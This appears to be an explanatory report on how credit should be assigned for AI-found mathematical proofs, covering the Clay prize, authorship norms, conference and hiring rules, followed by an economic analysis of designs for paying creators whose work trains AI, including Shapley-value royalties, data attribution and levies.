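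The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solving the Riemann hypothesis and six other problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows payment only after refereed publication, two more years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean file on a personal website is not a refereed publication, though the institute can relax its conditions on the publisher if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. If a journal published a readable proof in mid-2027, the institute could award the prize in mid-2029 at the earliest.

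The rules never mention AI. They allow the institute to pay one person, several solvers or their heirs, with no provision for a model. They also award the prize for a published solution, so the first article to qualify might come from someone who only explained the Lean proof. The institute could still include Alpöge, because it can add anyone whose earlier published work is crucial to a solution.

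On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but stood by the principles behind its rules, which it described as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). Its eventual decision may give little help to others who have to divide credit between a person and a model, because the rules keep the institute's deliberations secret for 50 years unless its board and advisers agree to release them.

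### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Another Clay problem is whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17.

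Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method for fluids driven by an irregular force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, then spent about a year extending it to smooth forces, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement.

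Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, and Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denies any ties to other research. Gusev and Bernal Neira decline to say who is right. Even if nobody at OpenAI saw the prompts, a rumour that a problem was close to being solved would help a company decide where to spend its computing budget. An outside estimate is that such a run would cost a customer several million dollars or more. Mathematicians have no convention for crediting someone who only showed that a problem was within reach.

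The usual priority rule credits whoever publishes the full result first, which may now discourage openness. At the speed of OpenAI's run, a company could finish a problem within five days of a mathematician posting a promising method. The mathematician would do better to keep the method secret until the whole proof is ready, a habit that Oldenburg persuaded researchers to give up in the seventeenth century. Clay's provision for earlier published work does give people a reason to post partial results, but few results have a prize with such a rule.

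OpenAI has said it will not claim the Clay prize. On 11 September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as benchmarks. OpenAI later set up an advisory group of mathematicians on how to assess and announce results. Gusev and Bernal Neira welcome both steps but doubt that companies holding back would change much, because anyone with access to the models can use them on open problems. The dispute has also changed because, as Williams reports, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

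### Why journals won't list a model as an author

Journals require a human author who answers for the work. Lovén (2026) argues in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* that they do so because naming individuals keeps credit and responsibility together. An author who gains from a good paper also has to correct a bad one and loses standing if it turns out to be careless or stolen, while a model has no career to damage. Lovén adds that naming the model is necessary but doesn't tell readers which ideas came from the person and which from the software.

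But a person can also sign a paper without understanding it. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complained that nobody could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, though the independent checks soon answered that doubt.

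The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer, although Lean leaves the author less to check. It verifies that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, but a person still has to make sure that the statement written in Lean is the theorem the paper announces, and that the paper credits the ideas it uses. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, which would answer most of the association's objection if he succeeds.

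Anthropic took a different approach with its next famous problem, the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. On 2 December it posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the question. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

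The signature is honest in that no person takes credit for a model's idea. But if the paper overlooked earlier work, Claude can't answer for that, so the complaint would go to Anthropic, which also gets the publicity when the paper is praised. Adding the company's name to the signature would have made this clearer. The signature also conflicts with the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, who quotes it in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people, on the ground that human labour lies behind every AI result.

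Disclosure rules are the usual alternative to naming a model as author, and they depend on honesty. Nobody could pass off 17 million lines of code as one person's unaided work, but a mathematician who privately got a five-page proof from a model could rewrite it by hand and submit it as their own. AI detectors can't help because they test wording, and, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a theorem isn't tied to any particular wording.

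A rewritten theorem is even harder to trace to AI than the fine-tuned models' prose was in the blind reading experiment, so no realistic penalty would make disclosing AI use the better choice. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which only about a fifth of people who wrote with a model disclosed it.

### Whether an unexplained proof counts

Nobody has yet earned the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis if a proof has to be something people understand. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something mathematicians can share, follow and learn from. They say proofs are special because a reader can in principle check one without taking anybody's word for it. Mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but a reader who understands the ideas can find them. Someone who accepts 17 million lines of Lean has to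 trust the checking software and learns very little. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The definition fits why many mathematicians do mathematics better than it fits how they work. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians constantly rely on results outside their own field that they haven't checked. Some human proofs also don't meet the definition. Referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it, so a machine later did. Many theorems also assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold whether or not the Lean file counts as a proof.

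Under De Toffoli and Duede's standard, the credit would go to whoever makes the argument intelligible, even if they had no part in finding it. This would reward valuable work, but understanding is hard to measure. A fluent summary can skip the difficult steps and still leave readers feeling that they understand the argument. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account of the Riemann proof, which he published with a statement of exactly which steps are taken on trust. All expositors could be asked to do the same, because without a rule like this the easiest way to meet the standard is to write a confident summary.

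### Rewarding explanation over being first

Tao agrees that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. But his main argument is about incentives. Mathematicians working on a hard problem used to invent techniques, train students and write textbooks along the way, so rewarding the first proof rewarded all of that too. An AI can produce the proof without that other work. Tao sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

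In Tao's account, a result passes through five stages. Someone finds a proof, checks it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb and accept it, and finally someone works it into the standard theory that students learn. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs will pile up at the later ones, where mathematicians work mostly unpaid and for little prestige. De Toffoli and Duede note that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October alone. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining results, refereeing and writing definitive accounts.

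*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes someone who is less impressed by the winner when a dozen labs are close to the same discovery. Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose each lab would take 24 months on average to solve a problem, and has the same chance of succeeding each month until it does. If two labs are trying, the loser needs another 24 months on average after the winner finishes. If twelve are trying, one of the other eleven will get there about two months later on average. The winner then gets all the credit for a result the world would have had about two months later anyway. The same speaker concedes that nobody can check whether a discovery would have happened anyway.

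The second half of Tao's proposal has already had something like a trial. According to McBurnett, these things happened within days of the Riemann announcement:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 300,000 lines.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation, which three AI systems wrote at his direction.
- About ninety people and their coding agents examined a rival 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a human mathematician. They found 293 false statements in it, and showed that its argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

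Tao wants to reward all of this work, and AI did much of it. If universities counted expositions, ambitious authors could generate them in bulk, and committees would again have to ask who did the thinking. Tao expects AI to get better at explanation, but says that for now it tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush past the interesting ones. He also warns that very smooth text lacks the clumsy passages that used to show readers where the difficulty lay. An author could, however, ask the AI to add such passages.

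The later stages are harder to fake because they depend on other mathematicians choosing to use a result. But a university usually has to decide on a young mathematician within a few years, and a proof can take decades to reach the textbooks.

Others expect what earns credit to change anyway. McBurnett quotes Slava Gerovitch and the mathematician Pavel Etingof, who consults for Anthropic. The two compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make gold. They expect mathematicians to gain recognition instead for teaching and synthesis, which used to earn them little. For the reasons above, that will work only while readers can tell whose understanding they are seeing.

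Under Tao's practical test, nobody should publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* objects that a proof would then count only if human experts accept it. The objection has some force, since an outsider with a correct proof would need the approval of people who may dislike how the outsider found it. The test would also keep correct results from others who could use them. A milder version would let anyone publish a verified proof, labelled as unexplained, and reserve credit for people who can explain it.

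### STOC's video rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is running an experiment similar to Tao's test. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and that such authors can't answer basic questions at a conference. The 99-member programme committee voted to adopt the new rules for 2027.

STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to be human, give their names and post their papers publicly. It limits each author to five submissions. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. Each paper also needs a video, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in it and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but can't present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

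The cap has done little to limit the number of papers. The previous two conferences each received about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The list might have been longer without the cap, but 333 people writing alone could produce that many papers without exceeding it.

The video is a better idea because it restores something like a quality signal. An author who understands a proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't must first learn the material, which may take weeks, or read from a script and risk the reviewers noticing.

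The video requirement has several weaknesses. A recording can't answer questions, so a well-rehearsed script might pass. Only one author has to appear, so the others get credit without being tested. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, so some will probably go unwatched. A nervous speaker with a good proof may also do badly. And because reviewers now see authors' names, well-known researchers may get an easier hearing, as they did in Cole's study of physics papers.

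FOCS, another leading theory conference, is considering changes for 2027. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open for responses until 4 January, though the answers won't bind the organisers.

### Judging job candidates on three papers

A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change to hiring, according to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

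The limit weakens the reward for volume but doesn't remove it, because a candidate with more papers has more to choose from. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1. The best three of *n* papers have an average quality of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.50 for someone with three papers, 0.82 for someone with ten and 0.94 for someone with thirty. An eleventh paper raises the average by only about 0.015, whereas a committee that counted papers would give it as much weight as the first. So the limit removes most of the reason to write an eleventh paper but little of the reason to write a fourth.

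The cut-off date favours people who were already publishing. An applicant with twelve papers from before July 2026 can list all twelve plus three newer ones, while a student who started publishing afterwards can list only three. The difference will fade as older papers become less relevant, but this year's students will be looking for jobs before then.

The test of understanding is the stronger half of the proposal. A committee with a shortlist of five candidates can question each for an hour about one theorem, including their failed attempts. An AI can prepare someone for such an interview, but a candidate who can answer an hour of unexpected questions about a proof has probably learned it.

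### Removing the reason to hide AI use

Gusev and Bernal Neira think institutions should stop trying to establish who did the work. They reached this view after an experiment in which they gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that would take the two researchers months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

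They argue that nobody can enforce a rule requiring proof of human contribution. Honest authors would face false accusations, and anyone willing to rewrite a model's output would escape detection. People hide AI use because others trust them less when they admit it, so the proposed remedy is to remove that penalty. Journals and universities would judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how thoroughly people or machines have checked it. Readers would use a statement that AI found the proof only to decide what kinds of mistake to look for. Universities would also stop counting papers.

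The best feature of this system is that it would let people be honest about using AI without risking their reputations. At present, only people with secure reputations can disclose it with little risk. Tao, a Fields medallist, reports that AI helped him with the literature search, diagrams and some of the text of his essay, and saying so will hardly hurt him. A doctoral student who wrote the same note might reasonably worry about being judged for it.

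The system would also reward whoever can pay for the most computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that two equally able researchers with unequal budgets would produce unequal work, and that hiring committees would credit the difference to the researchers. Authors could also game the system. A flawless Lean proof can prove something weaker than the paper's title suggests if the author chose convenient definitions. Gusev and Bernal Neira want experts to audit a random sample of accepted claims and publish the error rate. They don't expect AI reviewers alone to be enough, since similar models miss similar errors. In one study they cite, a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

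They also doubt that researchers' motives would stay the same. Recognition means less when anyone with an AI subscription could have produced the result, and a puzzle may be less satisfying once a machine has solved it. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and wrote that he lost a guiding light when it was proved.

The proposal works best for judging results. An engineer who needs a theorem doesn't care who found it, but a university hiring a mathematician does, so the candidate still has a reason to present the machine's ideas as their own. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they don't know how to reward what people contribute that agents can't, because the answer may change with each new model. Hour-long interviews would give universities some of the missing information and make hiding AI use less worthwhile, since the committee would judge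 the candidate's understanding directly. A committee has time for five interviews, but nobody has time to interview everyone who wrote 1,665 papers.

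## Designs for paying creators whose work trains AI

Paying creators whose work trains AI requires deciding who pays, who receives the money and on what basis. The four main designs are individual licences between creators and AI firms, equal shares of AI revenue, shares weighted by each creator's measured contribution, and a collective fund financed through bargaining or a levy.

The designs differ in whether they reward new work or only past work. The novelist in the earlier example needs 4,000 buyers at $5 to recover $20,000 worth of time. If AI firms will pay $3,000 to train on the new novel, the number falls to 3,400. If they pay $3,000 for an older novel, whether or not the author writes another, the number stays at 4,000.

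The designs also divide the money differently. Suppose two illustrators, Ana and Ben, draw in overlapping styles. An AI firm earns an extra $60 if it trains on Ana's pictures alone, $40 if it trains on Ben's alone and $80 if it trains on both.

### Individual licences

Under individual licences, the firm bargains with each illustrator separately. Ana's pictures add only $40 to what the firm earns with Ben's, so it won't pay her more than that. Ben's add only $20 to what it earns with Ana's, so it won't pay him more than $20. The firm therefore pays at most $60 for pictures that together earn it $80, and a firm with no rivals would probably pay much less. If Ana's and Ben's pictures were interchangeable, so that the firm earned $60 from one set or both, neither illustrator could hold out for any payment, because the firm could use the other's pictures instead. A publisher with thousands of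 books has a much stronger bargaining position because it can withhold all of them at once.

Whether a licence encourages new work depends on its terms. A single payment for a back catalogue rewards only past work, while a licence that pays for each new picture gives an illustrator a reason to keep drawing. Dai and colleagues point out that a firm could sign contracts for future work even if the law let it train on published work for free. But finding and bargaining with millions of illustrators in advance would be expensive, so such contracts are more practical for a commissioned dataset than for the whole web.

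### Equal shares of AI revenue

Under equal sharing, the firm puts part of its AI revenue into a pool and divides the pool equally among the creators who contributed. This avoids both bargaining and measurement. If the pool were the whole $80, Ana and Ben would get $40 each, even though Ana's pictures are worth more to the firm.

The bigger weakness of equal shares is that a creator gains almost nothing by doing better work. Suppose a firm divides half its AI revenue equally among 10,000 illustrators. If one of them draws something that brings in an extra $100, that illustrator's payment rises by half a cent. A new member who contributes one careless sketch gets as much as anyone else.

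Paying per work instead of per person rewards new work, but it also rewards quantity, which machines supply most cheaply. If a $1,000 pool covers 100 handmade pictures, each earns $10. If someone then uploads 900 machine-made pictures, that person collects $900 and the payment for each handmade picture falls to $1. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that volume-based pay can encourage such flooding unless the platform can control the use of AI.

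Chaimanowong proposes a way to share platform revenue with creators that doesn't require an AI detector. In the model, AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, so without intervention some genres become crowded and others neglected. The platform can pay creators a share of its revenue based on the kind of content and how crowded that kind is, regardless of how the content was made. Chaimanowong shows that a simple rule of this type can lead people to make more valuable content by hand and also raise the platform's profit. However, the model assumes that AI users accept whatever the AI produces. AI users who can target the neglected genres would also collect the payments.

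### Shares weighted by contribution

The obvious way to measure a creator's contribution is to remove it and see what changes. This leave-one-out measure gives Ana $40 and Ben $20, the same amounts that limited their licences, and leaves $20 unassigned. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the whole amount. A creator's Shapley value is the average amount their work adds when the firm adds the creators' work one at a time, taken over every possible order.

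| Order in which the firm adds the work | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | $60 | $20 |
| Ben, then Ana | $40 | $40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $50 | $30 |

In general, write *v*(*S*) for the value of a group *S* of creators and *n* for the number of creators. Creator *i*'s Shapley value is the sum, over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

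The bracket is what *i* adds to the group, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the full value, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to people who add nothing, and gives each person the same total whether it divides revenues separately or together.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, built a royalty scheme on this rule. They use probability instead of revenue because nobody can observe what a model would have earned without Ana's pictures. For a particular output, *v*(*S*) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the output becomes when the developer adds the work of group *S* to public-domain training material.

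Suppose that training on Ana's pictures makes a model 16 times as likely to produce a certain image, training on Ben's makes it 4 times as likely, and training on both makes it 32 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 4, 2 and 5. Ana contributes 4 if her pictures are added first and 3 if they are added after Ben's, for an average of 3.5. Ben's average is 1.5. Ana's share of the royalties is 3.5 / 5, or 70%. If a user pays $1 for the image and the developer sets aside half for creators, Ana gets 35 cents and Ben gets 15.

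Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They started with a model trained on other artists, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The artist whose style an image resembled received the largest share, and when an image mixed styles, the artists in the mixture received shares. The method also gave sensible results for text, with medical abstracts earning the most when the output was a medical abstract.

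Their test with company logos shows a weakness. Four brands, including Starbucks and Google, stood in for copyright owners, and the researchers asked the model for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which weren't among the four. The four shares came out nearly equal, which Wang and colleagues consider correct because it favours nobody. But shares always add up to 100%, however little the owners contributed, so the four companies would split the royalty for a logo to which they had contributed almost nothing. The developer could avoid this by shrinking the royalty pool when the owners' combined contribution is small.

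The scheme lets the developer decide how much to share, but Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to calculate the amount. They treat the developer as another participant, without whom the work is worth nothing. In the dollar example, the developer then gets $43.33, Ana $23.33 and Ben $13.33. The developer's share, 54%, doesn't depend on what the computers or engineers cost. The developer gets half when creators' contributions simply add up, and more when their work overlaps.

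Shapley shares reward new work better than equal shares do, because a picture earns a royalty whenever it changes what the model produces. But they also reward imitation. Suppose Ana's pictures are worth $60, and Ben then draws interchangeable ones that add nothing. The Shapley value doesn't depend on who came first, so each gets $30, and Ben has taken half of Ana's income. If Ben registers the same pictures again under another name, the $60 is split three ways and he collects $40. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners could inflate their shares with copies, and they leave the problem open.

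### How accurately anyone can measure contribution

An exact Shapley calculation needs a separate model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a billion for 30. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and they suggest calculating shares for a sample of outputs instead of every one. They say a very small owner's share would be tiny and partly random.

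Training-data attribution estimates how much particular works contributed to a model or an output without retraining the model. Most methods look at how a passage slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers during training, and give the passage a high score if those adjustments also make the output more likely. To check the scores, researchers remove some passages one at a time, retrain the model each time and measure how much the results change. They then compare the scores with the measured changes using a rank correlation, where 1 means that the scores put the passages in exactly the right order and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

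The accuracy of data attribution varies a lot with how the developer trains the model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods assumed a simpler training procedure than the one developers normally use. Correcting this raised the correlation to between 0.73 and 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For a newer model with about a billion parameters, the corrected method reached between 0.28 and 0.67. Scores fell as the adjustments at each training step got larger.

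If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to ordering a random pair of passages correctly about 59% of the time, and 0.84 to about 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outputs from larger models are also harder to score. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a best correlation of 0.85 on GPT-2, 0.64 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.63 on one with 7 billion. The most exact methods took about 20 minutes to score 64 outputs on GPT-2 and ran out of memory on the larger models when using a single high-end chip. A faster approximation scored the 7-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. But these tests used only 512 short passages of training data, roughly 50,000 words. A commercial model's training data is many millions of times larger, and comparing an output with all of it takes proportionally more computation unless the developer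 uses shortcuts that may reduce accuracy.

Even a method that did perfectly on these tests wouldn't settle who should get paid, because the tests compare its scores with the effect of removing one passage, the leave-one-out measure again. Two interchangeable articles would both correctly score close to zero, although removing both might seriously harm the model.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that ordinary attribution methods also fail when many works contain the same information. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one, and checked whether attribution ranked those documents at the top. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. Another method fell from 70% to 45%. Plain keyword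 search did well throughout, mostly because the invented facts used distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues found that the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few words in each one contained the fact. When they counted only the highest-scoring words, accuracy rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. So this failure may be largely fixable, at least for simple facts. But a style or a plot idea is spread over a whole book, and nobody can list the sentences that taught it to the model.

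These methods are probably accurate enough to divide a payment roughly among a few archives with very different contents. Errors on individual passages partly cancel out over a large archive, as long as they don't all favour the same owner. The methods are not accurate enough to calculate what a journalist's single article earned. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for methods that are more efficient and more faithful to the model, and notes that some contributors may be satisfied with public acknowledgement. That would suit people who share their work for recognition, and listing sources is much easier than calculating each one's share.

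A high share also doesn't prove that a developer should buy more of the same work. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), the examples that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A photographer whose pictures taught the model what a petrol pump looks like may earn a large share, even though another thousand such pictures would add nothing. If illustrators use last year's shares to decide what to draw this year, they may all produce work that no longer improves the model.

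### Bargaining through an intermediary

Ana and Ben could get more by bargaining together, since the firm loses the whole $80 if both refuse. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators. Music organisations such as ASCAP and BMI already license public performances on behalf of songwriters and publishers, mainly to spare everyone from negotiating separately. The proposed intermediary would also counter the power of a dominant buyer and decide how to divide the money.

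One design would pay creators in two parts, a price for each unit of effort and a fixed sum. In a simple case of Dai and colleagues' model with no fixed sum, a lone creator gets 50 cents for each dollar's worth of effort and supplies half a unit instead of the ideal one. The firm then makes 25 cents, and the creator makes 12.5 cents after subtracting the cost of the effort.

The intermediary pays the full $1 a unit, so the creator supplies the whole unit, at an effort cost of 50 cents. Without the fixed sums, the firm would pay out everything it earned and would leave as soon as it had to cover the intermediary's running costs. The fixed sums solve this by moving money from the creator to the firm without changing the reward for effort. If running costs are zero and the two sides split the 50-cent gain equally, the creator pays the firm 25 cents through the intermediary. The creator then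 makes 25 cents, twice as much as before, and the firm still makes 25 cents.

This design rewards new work most directly, because each extra unit of effort still earns the creator a full dollar. The fixed sums could also include a subsidy for creators who would otherwise leave. To divide the creators' gain, Dai and colleagues use a method related to the Shapley value. They imagine everyone's effort rising together from zero to the ideal level, and add up what each creator contributes along the way. Original creators get more, which corrects the originality penalty that lone creators face.

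But the intermediary in the model has full information: it can observe effort, and it knows how original each creator is, how burdensome they find effort and what they could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues call this a benchmark and say the proposal isn't a finished policy. The assumption is especially awkward because their curse of precision depends on the firm not knowing who is original. They argue that the firm can't know this because originality depends on how a work compares with everything else and is hard to verify at the time of purchase. An intermediary would face the same difficulty, and creators would have a strong incentive to claim to be original.

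Dai and colleagues also argue that creators who agree on prices together would probably need an exemption from American competition law. They add that lawmakers would have to choose between voluntary and compulsory membership. A voluntary organisation might lose bargaining power as members made separate deals, whereas a compulsory one would include creators who object to AI training altogether.

### A levy or collective fund

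Under a levy, the law charges AI firms a set amount, such as a percentage of their revenue, and a fund distributes the money, so payment doesn't depend on bargaining. A related rule, the statutory licence, lets firms train without permission if they pay a set fee. Chaimanowong mentions that European Union bodies have been considering one. American law already has statutory licences for recording songs and for cable systems that carry broadcast television.

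Dai and colleagues expect that setting a price for work used to train AI will get harder. Today's books and pictures have long histories of sales to people, which give regulators a starting point. If AI firms become the main buyers of new work, regulators will have no separate market price to copy.

A levy can compensate creators for harm that the other designs don't cover. A novelist who loses readers to dilution may never have had a book in any training set. A payment based on contribution would then be zero, but a fund financed by the levy can still pay that novelist.

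Whether a levy encourages new work depends on how the fund shares out the money. A fund that pays according to past sales rewards established authors and does nothing for the next book. If the fund instead adds 50 cents to the author's income for each copy sold of a new novel, a novel that must earn its author $20,000 needs about 3,640 buyers instead of 4,000. Grants for unwritten books would go further, because they reduce the author's loss if nobody buys the book, but a committee would have to choose among proposals that AI makes easy to write.

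Authors could buy their own books to collect a top-up paid per copy. Novels with a lot of AI text would qualify too unless the fund excluded them, which would be hard because detectors miss nearly all text from fine-tuned models. If the fund had a fixed budget, a large number of successful AI novels would also shrink the top-up per copy, just as extra pages read lower the per-page rate on Kindle Unlimited.

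### How payment can increase displacement

Paying creators can also change the prices buyers see. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside its own AI pictures, much as Shutterstock does. The platform sets one price for all human-made pictures and another for AI pictures. The paper compares a rule without payment, under which creators must allow training if they want to sell on the site, with a rule that pays them. Under the second rule, creators can refuse, and those who agree get equal shares of part of the AI revenue.

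To illustrate how the result arises, suppose one creator makes pictures of quality 0.4 and another makes pictures of quality 0.8. Their styles lie at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and buyers' tastes are spread evenly along it. A picture's value to a buyer is its quality minus the distance between the buyer's taste and the creator's style. AI pictures match every buyer's taste exactly, and their quality is 0.1 plus half of each creator's quality, or 0.7 in total. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales and, under the payment rule, share half the AI revenue. Staying on the site costs a creator 0.0375 times their quality, which is 0.015 for the weaker one.

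| | Training without payment | Training with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 10% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 50% | 5% |
| Buyers choosing AI | 40% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Platform's profit | 0.370 | 0.351 |

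Without payment for training, the weaker creator earns 10% × 0.30 × ½ = 0.015, which just covers the cost of staying. If the platform raised the price from 0.30 to 0.35, the share of buyers choosing the weaker creator would fall from 10% to 5%, and that creator's income would fall to about 0.009. The creator would then leave and take their pictures out of the training data, which would make the AI worse. The platform therefore keeps human-made pictures cheap to protect its supply of data.

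Paying creators a share of AI revenue removes this reason for restraint. AI revenue is 95% × 0.70 = 0.665. Half of it goes to the creators, about 0.166 each, which is far more than the weaker one needs to stay. The platform can now charge 0.75 for human-made pictures, more than anyone would pay for the weaker creator's work. That creator therefore sells nothing but earns eleven times as much as before, although the AI is no better or cheaper.

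Creators gain overall, but buyers lose almost all their previous gains because the platform prices AI pictures at exactly what they are worth to buyers. The platform also loses a little, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. In the model, a platform is more likely to prefer paying creators when their costs are high, because protecting their sales then costs the platform more. A platform that volunteers to pay may therefore no longer need its creators to make sales.

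The example exaggerates how well the unpaid rule protects sales, because its cost factor of 0.0375 is the highest at which both creators would have stayed on the site before AI arrived. At half that cost factor, the weaker creator would sell to only about 4% of buyers without payment. The finding that the payment rule displaces the weaker creator is more robust. Buyers might need some effort to get the picture they want from the AI, but in this example that effort would have to reduce the picture's value to them by about 0.58, most of its quality, before the weaker creator sold anything under the payment rule.

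Weighting the shares by quality doesn't bring the buyers back either, because it doesn't change any prices. It would cut the weaker creator's income from 0.166 to 0.111 and give the difference to the stronger one. If the weaker creator's pictures improved the AI very little, a weighted share might not cover the cost of staying, whereas an equal share would.

The model depends on creators being able to withdraw their work when they leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures has less reason to protect sales. The threat to leave is also much weaker when there are many creators, because losing one of two removes a large part of the training data, while losing one of a million removes almost none. On a site that large, the platform's prices may give unpaid photographers little protection, so paying them would cause less additional displacement.

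The result also holds only if one company controls both prices. That fits a stock-image marketplace, but a chatbot developer doesn't set the price of novels, so paying novelists for training wouldn't raise the price of their books in this way.

For people who create partly for an audience, payment does not fully replace sales. The weaker illustrator in the example has more money but no buyers. In the effort formula, *r* has risen, but *m* may have fallen if part of the illustrator's satisfaction came from people choosing the pictures. Luo and colleagues count only income and costs, so their finding that payment makes creators better off does not account for this possible loss.

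They also treat quality as fixed and leave the effect on new work open, but their formulas suggest what it might be. Suppose the weaker creator improves from 0.4 to 0.5. Without payment, the platform adjusts its prices so that this creator still only covers the cost of staying and gains nothing from the improvement. With payment, the creator's income rises from 0.166 to 0.183, while the cost of staying rises by only about 0.004. Equal sharing therefore rewards better work when there are two creators, because each gets half the creators' pool. With 10,000 creators, each would get a ten-thousandth of it, and the payment would keep people on the site but give them little reason to draw anything better.

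## Settlements, licences, laws and labels in practice

Creators have so far received money from AI companies mainly through lawsuits and private licences. Neither closely follows any of the economists' designs. The largest payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which compensates them for pirated copies of their books, not for the use of those books to train AI.

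### What Anthropic is paying for

Anthropic bought and scanned printed books, and it downloaded millions of book files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a pirate library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called the distinction somewhat nuanced.

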